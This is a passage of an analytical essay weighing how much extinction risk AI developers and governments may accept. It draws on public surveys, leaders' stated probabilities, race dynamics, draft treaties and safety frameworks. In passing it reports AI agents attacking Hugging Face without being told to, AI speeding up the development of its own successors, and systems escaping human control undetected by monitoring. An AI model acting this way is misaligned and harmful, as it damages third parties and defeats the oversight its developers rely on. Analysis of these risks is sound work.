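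The participants who said "never" thus behaved rather like people with a low threshold, which is not necessarily inconsistent. Baron and Leshner argue that anyone who accepts a small probability of a harm for some benefit should also accept a large probability of it for a bigger benefit, unless the benefit's value has a maximum. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's model of absolute priorities includes such a maximum.

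If people treated human extinction the same way, they would ignore the risk from crossing a street and reject the AI risks that researchers usually discuss, which are 1% or more. But wheat that might kill a few wild species is a poor substitute for a technology that might kill everyone. People would probably refuse more often if human extinction were at stake, and they might accept the risk only at a far lower probability.

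### How bad do people think extinction is?

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about how much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99% of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The psychology of existential risk* on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. As Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*, they used a slightly changed version of Parfit's comparison between three outcomes. People who think the larger difference is between near-extinction and complete extinction judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

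Schubert and colleagues found that participants thought humanity needs to prevent extinction, but did not generally find it uniquely bad. They conclude that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate death and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. When extinction meant losing a utopian future, participants did find it uniquely bad.

If members of the public refuse to risk extinction, their main reason is probably the number of people who would die. That gives little support to an absolute rule that applies only to extinction. Still, judging how bad an outcome is differs from judging which risks are permissible. Someone could think that extinction and near-extinction are almost equally bad and also hold that nobody may risk either for profit.

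The finding about utopia is awkward for AI developers who promise a wonderful future. That promise gives people a reason to accept some risk, but it also makes extinction seem worse, because more would be lost. Which effect is stronger depends on whether humanity could reach the same future later and more safely.

### What surveys about AI ask

Since December 2022, Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies public awareness of existential risks, has been asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, with the most probable first. It counts people as aware of the danger from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. The organisation's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the result for a sample of 300, with a margin of error of about five percentage points if the sample were random. Rethink Priorities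 (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain which three things would be most likely to cause extinction in the next hundred years.

Neither question was about what chance of extinction people would tolerate. Someone could list AI and still think the risk is worth taking, or list nuclear war, climate change and pandemics instead and think even a 0.1% risk from AI would be outrageous. People who think extinction is practically impossible were still asked for three causes, so naming AI does not show that a person considers it at all likely to cause extinction.

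Asking whether companies should build superintelligence before anyone has shown it to be safe would come closer to testing whether people refuse this trade. But many people could answer no because they see little harm in waiting, and the same people might accept a 1% risk of extinction if the only alternative were never having the technology. They might also disagree about whether "safe" means no risk or a very small one.

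Researchers asking people for the highest chance of extinction they would tolerate would have to specify the benefit and say whether AI would reduce other dangers to humanity. They would also have to decide how to count people who refuse to name a figure. Lim and Baron report that many people refuse to give any amount when asked how much money they would take in return for losing a public good. If even one refusal counts as an infinite price, the average price is infinite, whatever everyone else says. But when the question is about the highest acceptable probability, a refusal counts as zero. If nine people would accept 1% and one refuses, the average is 0.9%, so the refusal hardly affects the result. A pollster could therefore give absolutists almost complete control over the average, or almost none, by choosing which question to ask.

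### A moral limit or a way to avoid the question?

Some evidence suggests that people refuse trades partly to avoid thinking about them. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier, because a person who rules out a trade no longer has to weigh it. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 52 people imagined they were the American president and had to cut one of two government programmes. When they had a protected value for both, they said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when they had a protected value for neither. Yet in about two-thirds of the cases with two protected values, they saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one of them.

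Politicians may also have an incentive to encourage this kind of avoidance. *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a study of views on abortion in which the more carefully politicians explained the trade-off, the less their own supporters trusted and respected them. Their opponents did not think much better of them, and only deeply ambivalent students preferred the careful explanation. If voters react the same way to AI, a candidate who explains what people would give up by delaying it and how much danger they would avoid may lose to one who denies any trade-off. That would make informed democratic consent harder to obtain.

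Other findings fit better with the view that these refusals reflect a genuine moral limit. Many refusals remained after people were asked directly to think of exceptions. In an online experiment with 50 participants, Baron and Leshner let people say that exceptions exist but never occur in real life, or that people cannot recognise them reliably. Participants chose one of these answers in only 13.5% of cases, while in 38% they said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. The attitudes that accompany protected values are also consistent with each other, because a person who follows a rule about their own conduct has a reason to care who does the harm. Many moral philosophers defend rules of this kind.

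People hold on to prejudices too, so persisting in a refusal does not make it correct. Accepting the trade once the risk falls to one in ten million does not show that the refusal was mere bias, since a person may sensibly treat a minute risk differently from a large one. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but they add that someone who accepts a trade may still demand a very large benefit. The evidence counts against taking "never" literally, but much less against the view that only an enormous benefit could justify a serious chance of extinction.

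People's behaviour also seems to contradict their refusals. Someone who says that no chance of extinction is acceptable may still fly with a cough, vote for a government that keeps nuclear weapons, and pay for AI products from a company whose head has publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices may contradict what they say about sacred values, and economists usually give more weight to the choices.

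But choices are poor evidence here, because one subscription makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives, and voters seldom get a candidate who would give up nuclear weapons safely. Baron and Leshner observe that people who find they have violated one of their values may regret the act and keep the value. Regret may therefore help us tell which refusals people really hold. Few people who learned that crossing a street has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending humanity would wish they had stayed at home. Most would decide they had never meant to rule out risks like that. But an engineer who came to believe that her project had a 5% chance of killing everyone might well regret having worked on it.

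## May developers proceed at the probabilities AI leaders cite?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on whether AI systems will do what people intend, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was writing after his colleague Jacob Coxon had left and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that the risk from today's models was low, and that researchers did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

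Anthropic and its competitors have continued to develop AI. A developer can defend this by arguing that the benefits justify a risk of this size, or that the risk would be no smaller if the company stopped, because others would carry on.

### Who has said what

The best-known figure is Dario Amodei's 10–25%. He gave it in a 2023 interview as the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether because people misuse AI or because AI systems go wrong by themselves. It is therefore not an estimate of extinction, although *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) lists it beside Elon Musk's as his probability of "doom". Amodei's figure implies a 5–12.5% chance of extinction if half of these catastrophes would end in it, and a 1–2.5% chance if only a tenth would.

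People also use "catastrophic" for disasters much smaller than extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports a survey in which experts gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information by 2030, and presumably few of them expect false information to end humanity.

Other statements are explicitly about extinction. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* reports an interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The table also includes Sam Altman's answer to a question about a 10% chance of extinction, from Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"* (2026).

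| Person | Probability | Event | Occasion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | Interview, 2023 | Scribner |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | No occasion given | Shontell |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Gives no figure | Extinction by the end of the decade | Interview with Fortune, 11 September 2026 | Prothom Alo |
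| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | CNN, 12 August 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within a decade | BBC Newsnight, 9 September 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Post on X, September 2026 | Financial Express |
| Nate Soares | Above 50% | No humans left in a decade | Interview, October 2026 | Business Today |
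| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No date given | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | Post on X | Scribner |

Several AI leaders and researchers give no probability. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind accepts that the risk is above zero but regards any figure as a guess (Basir, 2026, *Can AI cause human extinction?*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November 2026 Hinton spoke only of a "significant chance" that AI could exterminate people.

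Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. He also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. These remarks are compatible, because someone who can only guess at the risk would be unwise to feel 99% sure of safety.

### The views at 1%, 10% and 25%

The table shows what would have to be true for each view to permit a launch if AI development as a whole had a 1%, 10% or 25% chance of causing extinction. It does not yet account for what rivals would do. The two growth rows keep the earlier assumption that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and assume that people run the risk once. The waiting row assumes that safety research halves the risk every year.

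| View | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist view | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | Success saves 81 million lives | Success saves 890 million lives | Success saves 2.7 billion lives |
| Economic growth, coefficient of 1 | Consumption rises by 6% for good | Consumption nearly doubles | Consumption rises more than sevenfold |
| Economic growth, coefficient of 2 | Consumption rises by 6% for good | Consumption triples | Forbidden |
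| Bostrom's model, now or never | Success adds 5 months to each life | Success adds 4.4 years | Success adds 13.3 years |
| Bostrom's model, with waiting | Launch now | Wait about a year and a half | Wait nearly three years |
| Consent | The people exposed agree | The people exposed agree | The people exposed agree |

At a 1% probability of extinction, the views that weigh costs and benefits would permit development for much less than developers promise. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 81 million expected deaths, as many as now occur every 16 months, so a system that prevented most deaths for a few years would be enough to justify the risk. At 25%, these views disagree sharply. Someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should refuse the gamble for any amount of wealth, but 13 extra years of life would justify it in Bostrom's now-or-never model.

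Some limits are stricter. Growiec and Prettner's published limit of 0.28% rules out all three risks, and Aaronson's 2% rules out the two larger ones. A limit that counts 10¹⁶ future people also rules out all three, unless AI would lower other extinction risks by about as much as the risk it adds.

Even Bostrom's model, the most permissive of these, supports developers less than it seems to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels. If "greatly" means halving the risk each year, someone who cared only about the life expectancy of people now alive should still refuse to launch at a risk of 10% or 25%. A developer who believes extra time would reduce risk this much can justify launching at those levels only by showing that waiting is impossible,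 for example because a competitor would launch first.

People have not consented to any level of risk. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though he does not insist that everyone have a veto. He also predicts that most people would find it outrageous to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He thinks they would not answer 95%, or even 1%. He cites no survey, but the reaction would fit Tetlock's findings on sacred values.

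Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026, with a prospectus that mentioned "existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law required the company to warn buyers, while nobody asked the rest of the world whether it accepted the risk. People who thought the risk too high could decline to buy the shares, but that did not reduce their exposure to it.

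### One careful company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. He argues that a careful company can lower the risk for the whole industry, because other companies can adopt its published safety methods and competition for staff pushes them to match its practices. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, a process he calls a "Race to the Top".

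Suppose that several companies are building powerful AI, and that together they have a 20% chance of causing extinction. A careful company is deciding whether to join them. Its own system would have a 4% chance of causing extinction, but its safety methods would spread and lower the chance from the others to about 15.6%. If the dangers are independent, the total is then

1 − 0.96 × 0.844 ≈ 19%.

Joining makes everyone slightly safer, including people who want nothing to do with AI, and prevents 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. A rule that puts survival first therefore requires the company to join, just as it required the state to sabotage its rival's experiment. An absolutist would forbid the company to join because its own system would have a 4% chance of causing extinction.

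Even if the numbers are right, they show only that joining is better than staying out, not that a 19% chance of extinction is acceptable. The argument wouldn't apply to a government that could stop all the companies at once.

### When every company makes the same claim

Suppose there are only three companies. If any two go ahead without the third, the risk of human extinction from AI is 20%. If all three do, it is 19%. Each company expects the other two to proceed and can truthfully say that joining them lowers the risk by one percentage point. So all three proceed, and together they create a 19% risk that would not exist if they had all stayed out.

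The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all presented their companies as safer than those already in the field. Coxon describes how this reasoning continues once the companies exist, with each reluctant to slow down because a rival could keep going.

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The careful company can answer that it controls only its own act, which is fair if it has really tried to get the others to stop and would stop if they did. But a company that used this defence while opposing an agreement to stop would be helping to create the situation it used as an excuse.

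A commenter on the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that a single company has little power to pause AI worldwide unless it helps coordinate everyone capable of building it. In the commenter's view, many arguments stop at the claim that this coordination is infeasible. The commenter expects that, without AI, literal extinction would remain very unlikely for many decades. If so, there is time to attempt an agreement, and a failed first attempt is a weak reason to give up.

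### Speeding up the race

The careful company could also bring the launch forward by hiring talented people, attracting investment and giving its competitors someone to beat. In the example, launching slightly earlier would cancel the whole benefit. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, launching six months earlier raises it from 19% back to 20%. If research halves the risk every year, launching 27 days earlier has the same effect.

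Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. That defence depends on comparing how fast other companies moved with how fast they would have moved without Anthropic. The record cannot establish that comparison, though it may show that other companies copied Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the Race to the Top also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

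Hinton thinks it is good that Anthropic warns people about the dangers, but he is not convinced that it should keep developing AI for fear that China will get there first. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he asks whether it is better to work for the most careful company and hope it wins, or to try to slow everything down. Someone could do both, as Amodei says he is doing, but the two aims conflict when the careful company has to move faster to stay ahead.

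### What others would do

Many people who believe in moral constraints would reject the defence even if joining did lower the total risk. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and produce more weapons. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

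George's refusal leaves the weapons' likely victims worse off, and if the careful company stays out, everyone faces an extra percentage point of risk. The people the constraint is supposed to protect might well ask the company to join. Absolutists face the same difficulty over the rival state's experiment. It shows that their view has bad consequences, though not that it is inconsistent.

The defence also looks weaker here than in the asteroid case because the rivals in the AI example, unlike an asteroid, can be persuaded to change course. They are people who can sign agreements and obey laws, and they might be going ahead because they expect the careful company to do so. Treating their decisions as fixed makes the defence too easy.

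Amodei's other concern is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *On extinction risk over time and AI* allows people to risk extinction to avoid a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship like the one in Orwell's *1984*. This exception doesn't help someone who ranks survival above everything else, because people would survive under the dictatorship. Someone who wants to avoid every existential catastrophe can use it, but has to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes would be.

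How urgent this concern is depends on who the rivals are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the most advanced work and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. If he is right, each company's closest rival is in the same country and subject to the same laws.

### The case for stopping now

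Soares thinks the danger comes mainly from organisations racing to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to give those systems the right goals. International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and redirect research to specific uses, such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars. He seems to believe his own estimate, since he has not paid into his pension for about ten years.

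His proposal matters even to people who think his estimate is far too high. If specialised systems could deliver half of the new medicines, only the other half counts as a reason to risk building superintelligence. Developers who cite the whole benefit of AI are comparing their plans with a world without AI, which almost nobody proposes.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* gives a different argument for stopping. Like Rendall's warning, it starts from the premise that humanity will die out if people keep accepting risks of extinction. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because the next generation can make the same promise. This argument doesn't rule out every risk, since people can accept one and refuse the next. But the worry about postponement is reasonable, and developers who say they will stop when things become too dangerous should be able to say now what would count as too dangerous.

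In a January 2026 essay, Amodei answered the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek power. He wrote that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat arguments about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience shows that such systems would behave harmlessly, Amodei should set out the reasoning. This seems fair, because the unpredictability Amodei describes makes confident predictions of safety less credible as well as confident predictions of doom. Amodei now writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and this is the claim his position most needs to support.

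### Doubts about the numbers

A developer might reply that the probabilities are worthless. LeCun thinks any estimate is a wild guess. International Business Times UK reports that RAND Corporation researchers reached two conclusions: AI could threaten extinction only if it had four separate abilities, and people would have time to respond because the threat would grow slowly. Scribner also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control.

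These are reasons to doubt a figure of 25%, and strong reasons to doubt 99.99%, but they are weaker as a defence of going ahead. Companies are trying to build more capable systems than today's, so the safety of present models is weak evidence that future ones will be safe. RAND's second conclusion depends on people noticing the danger and using the time well. And if all estimates are guesses, developers can't know that the risk is below an acceptable limit either.

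Even LeCun's comparison with nuclear holocaust is consistent with a risk that would be serious on many of the views. A nuclear holocaust is not especially unlikely. If its probability this century were 1%, and doom from AI were ten times less likely, the risk from AI would be 0.1%. If doom meant extinction, that would be 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, although the risk would be acceptable under most of the economic models.

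Experts as a group do not dismiss the danger. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 51% of AI researchers put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Almost half put it below 10%. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so these figures, too, are not probabilities of extinction.

### The calls to slow down

During 2026 several heads of AI companies began to say that AI was advancing too fast. In late July Altman said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself, according to OKDiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons: AI systems had been speeding up the development of their own successors since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without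 being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. In November he added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

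Altman promised to accept evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." But neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was also supportive, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

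These statements weaken the claim that nobody else would slow down. A company can no longer assume that its main rivals are determined to race, since their leaders have said publicly that they would rather not. Coordination still faces serious obstacles. Amodei says some forms of it would be legally difficult without government support, and Altman worries that an agreement could look like collusion. But OpenAI has paused training its most powerful models until it can make a case that continuing is safe, so a leading developer can stop for a while even if its competitors carry on.

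### How much risk do the leaders accept?

Altman has come closest to naming a limit. In the interview with Fortune, he called a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. He said he did not know how anyone could estimate the chance, but that companies had to avoid taking a risk of that size, whether it was 10%, 8% or 6%. Shontell, who interviewed him, paraphrases him as saying that no gamble with humanity is OK.

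Taken literally, the paraphrase makes Altman an absolutist, and an absolutist could not run OpenAI. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he had said in July that AI probably won't kill everyone, which allows that it might. Two days after the Fortune interview appeared, he explained that slowing down did not mean stopping. His statements fit a threshold view with a limit somewhere below 6%. Such a limit could still permit a 5% risk, which means 400 million expected deaths.

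Inferring a limit from the leaders' actions is harder. Someone who thinks the risk is 19% if their company keeps building AI and 20% if it stops has a reason to continue, even if they consider any risk above 0.1% unacceptable. Musk's and Amodei's work on AI therefore doesn't show that they find a 10% or 20% risk acceptable.

Amodei's views on a pause are better evidence. In his November essay, he calls a worldwide pause both infeasible and *undesirable*, partly because of AI's benefits. If he were continuing only because others would, he could call a pause desirable but infeasible. He also writes that nobody can reduce risks to precisely zero. So he holds a threshold view, and thinks careful development can bring the risk below his limit, which he doesn't specify. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a company could think safe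 AI is possible and still run a high risk while trying to build it.

Supporting a slowdown also implies a belief about the size of the risk. If a successful launch would prevent nearly all deaths, then by the earlier count, a year's delay causes as many expected deaths as a 0.8% chance of extinction. Anyone who supports a two-year delay, and counts only deaths among people now alive, must therefore think it would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1.6 percentage points, which would make full speed too dangerous by their own standards. But supporters may also be considering future generations, or lesser disasters such as the attack on the internet that Amodei describes, and then a smaller reduction would be enough.

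Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because safety concerns made it a bad moment. But Anthropic went ahead, and its founders presented the sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies usually list every danger they can think of in IPO filings, so Anthropic's warning about existential risk is weak evidence of how probable the company thinks it is. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, objects that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

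The sale also affects how far people can rely on the promise to stop. Channel 4 News reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure and has yet to make a net profit. Altman told Shontell he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or end AI development, and Amodei may be equally sincere. But a company with such commitments has a strong motive to judge that safe AI is still possible, and so far the people who would judge this are those who would lose most by stopping.

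## What would each view require of AI developers and governments?

A government could make this judgement instead of the companies, but it would need a rule for when development must stop. The absolutist view seems to offer the simplest rule, a permanent ban on any AI system that might cause extinction. Almost any system has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so a workable ban has to be limited to one kind of system, and most proposals target superintelligence.

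*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries that joined would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the language model DeepSeek-R1 needed. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. People could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

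A limit on computation would become less effective as researchers find better algorithms, which cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100, a common AI chip, could perform in about five hours. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would lead towards superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people now have the skills to do this research, so governments might be able to monitor them, but a permanent ban would have to keep working for as long as humanity lasts.

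### What would end a ban?

Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence want it to last only until someone has shown that superintelligence would be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In the organisers' polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo (Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

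The first condition requires broad agreement among scientists but doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. If nearly all of them were 99% sure that superintelligence would be safe, there would be a broad consensus, but also a 1% chance that they were wrong. The second condition is a form of collective consent, though the statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be.

The draft treaty sets more detailed conditions for lifting the restrictions. Governments might do so once researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a single project under global monitoring. A record of success would be better evidence than expert consensus alone, but it would come from weaker systems than the one researchers wanted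 to launch.

None of these conditions requires proof of zero risk, which nobody could provide. An absolutist can sign either document to stop development now. But if scientists met the conditions, the absolutist would have to either oppose lifting the ban or accept that a chance of extinction is permissible when the evidence of safety is good enough. The second option is a threshold view with a demanding standard of proof.

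A ban has its own risks, because a country might secretly break it. The researchers who drafted the treaty acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of succeeding under a ban, and its system would then have a 50% chance of causing extinction. The ban leaves a 5% risk of extinction. If a careful international project would prevent the covert one, a duty to choose the least risky path would require governments to lift the ban if the careful project carried a 3% risk, but to keep it if that risk were 8%. An absolutist would keep the ban in both cases.

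Absolutists would also have trouble with enforcement. If sanctions failed, the draft would let countries use other means to disrupt a forbidden project. A strict absolutist could not approve an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, because it would carry some chance of nuclear war and so of extinction. Someone who wants to minimise total risk could approve the attack if the forbidden project were more dangerous.

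That person also has a reason to prefer a treaty to stopping alone. The researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. An absolutist would tell an American company to stop even if others continued.

### One limit for all releases

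On the threshold view, governments could allow development if the risk was below a limit, but the limit would have to cover every company's systems together. If each of *n* releases has an independent probability *q* of causing extinction, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In Häggström's example of a 2% limit for each release, the total passes one half at the 35th release.

To keep the total below a limit *T*, each of *n* equally risky releases may have a probability of at most

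1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*n*).

If *T* is 1% and *n* is 35, this is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,500. Even that share means 2.3 million expected deaths among people now alive.

The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during three and a half years at the company. Three companies each launching models at that pace would reach thirty-five releases, and use up the whole 1%, in about the same time. Governments could not grant a new 1% every year either, because the chance of extinction over a century would then be 63%.

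The calculation assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be. If all the models are trained with the same method, and the danger depends only on whether that method is sound, 35 releases at 2% each might carry a total risk close to 2%. But a more capable model can expose a fault that made no difference in weaker ones, so a company can't assume that earlier releases have tested the method.

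Dividing the total equally would also work poorly, because a small update to a chatbot needs almost none of it, while the first system able to improve itself might need more than the total. Some common authority would have to decide how much each project may use. It would have to count training and testing as well as releases, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, use by the company's own staff and public release, and a total limit would have to cover all three.

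### Who has to prove that a system is safe?

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. At present the burden of proof often falls on those who want developers to stop. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI may continue until a court agrees. The draft treaty would reverse the burden by treating any unauthorised project above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

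The burden of proof can decide the outcome when nobody can measure the risk. Suppose the limit for a system is 0.03%, and competent experts give estimates from 0.001% to 10%. The launch goes ahead if a regulator has to prove that the risk is above the limit, but not if the developer has to prove that it is below. The developer knows most about the system and stands to profit from it, and a mistaken launch could be impossible to reverse, so there are good reasons to put the burden on the developer. But if no possible evidence would satisfy the regulator, the result is in effect a permanent ban. A regulator who holds a threshold view therefore has to say what evidence would be enough.

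A record of safe launches would not be enough. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per launch is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 comparable launches without a catastrophe. Thirty-five safe launches would rule out only risks above about 8%.

Tests before release have limits too, because Häggström points out that no finite number of them can cover every situation a model will encounter, and people keep discovering new abilities in models for months afterward. In 2023 OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without help. That was reasonable for a weak model, but "probably" is far too vague to show that a more dangerous one meets a limit of 0.03%.

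Developers can instead write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to make such arguments, and defines "safe enough" as not posing an unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly uses the phrase "acceptably safe" in a given context. Outsiders can use a safety case to check the developer's reasoning, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

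### What current rules say about acceptable risk

Companies mostly tie their safety requirements to levels of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level may not go into use until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level must meet the same requirement during development. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a 2025 policy, since rewritten, in which Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced certain risks "to acceptable levels". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the early policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient.

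OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice, defines three capability tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It does not yet define tiers for harmful manipulation. At the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability. They require safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The EU code also sets no maximum probability of extinction, and leaves companies to define their own tiers and justify the remaining risk.

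The framework's definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many. A level of risk that is acceptable for the smallest of these disasters could be far too high for extinction, so a single standard of "acceptable" cannot sensibly cover both.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* says that another member of staff must look for holes in the argument and write a dissent. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each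 veto the run. Mowshowitz thinks these rules would be a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

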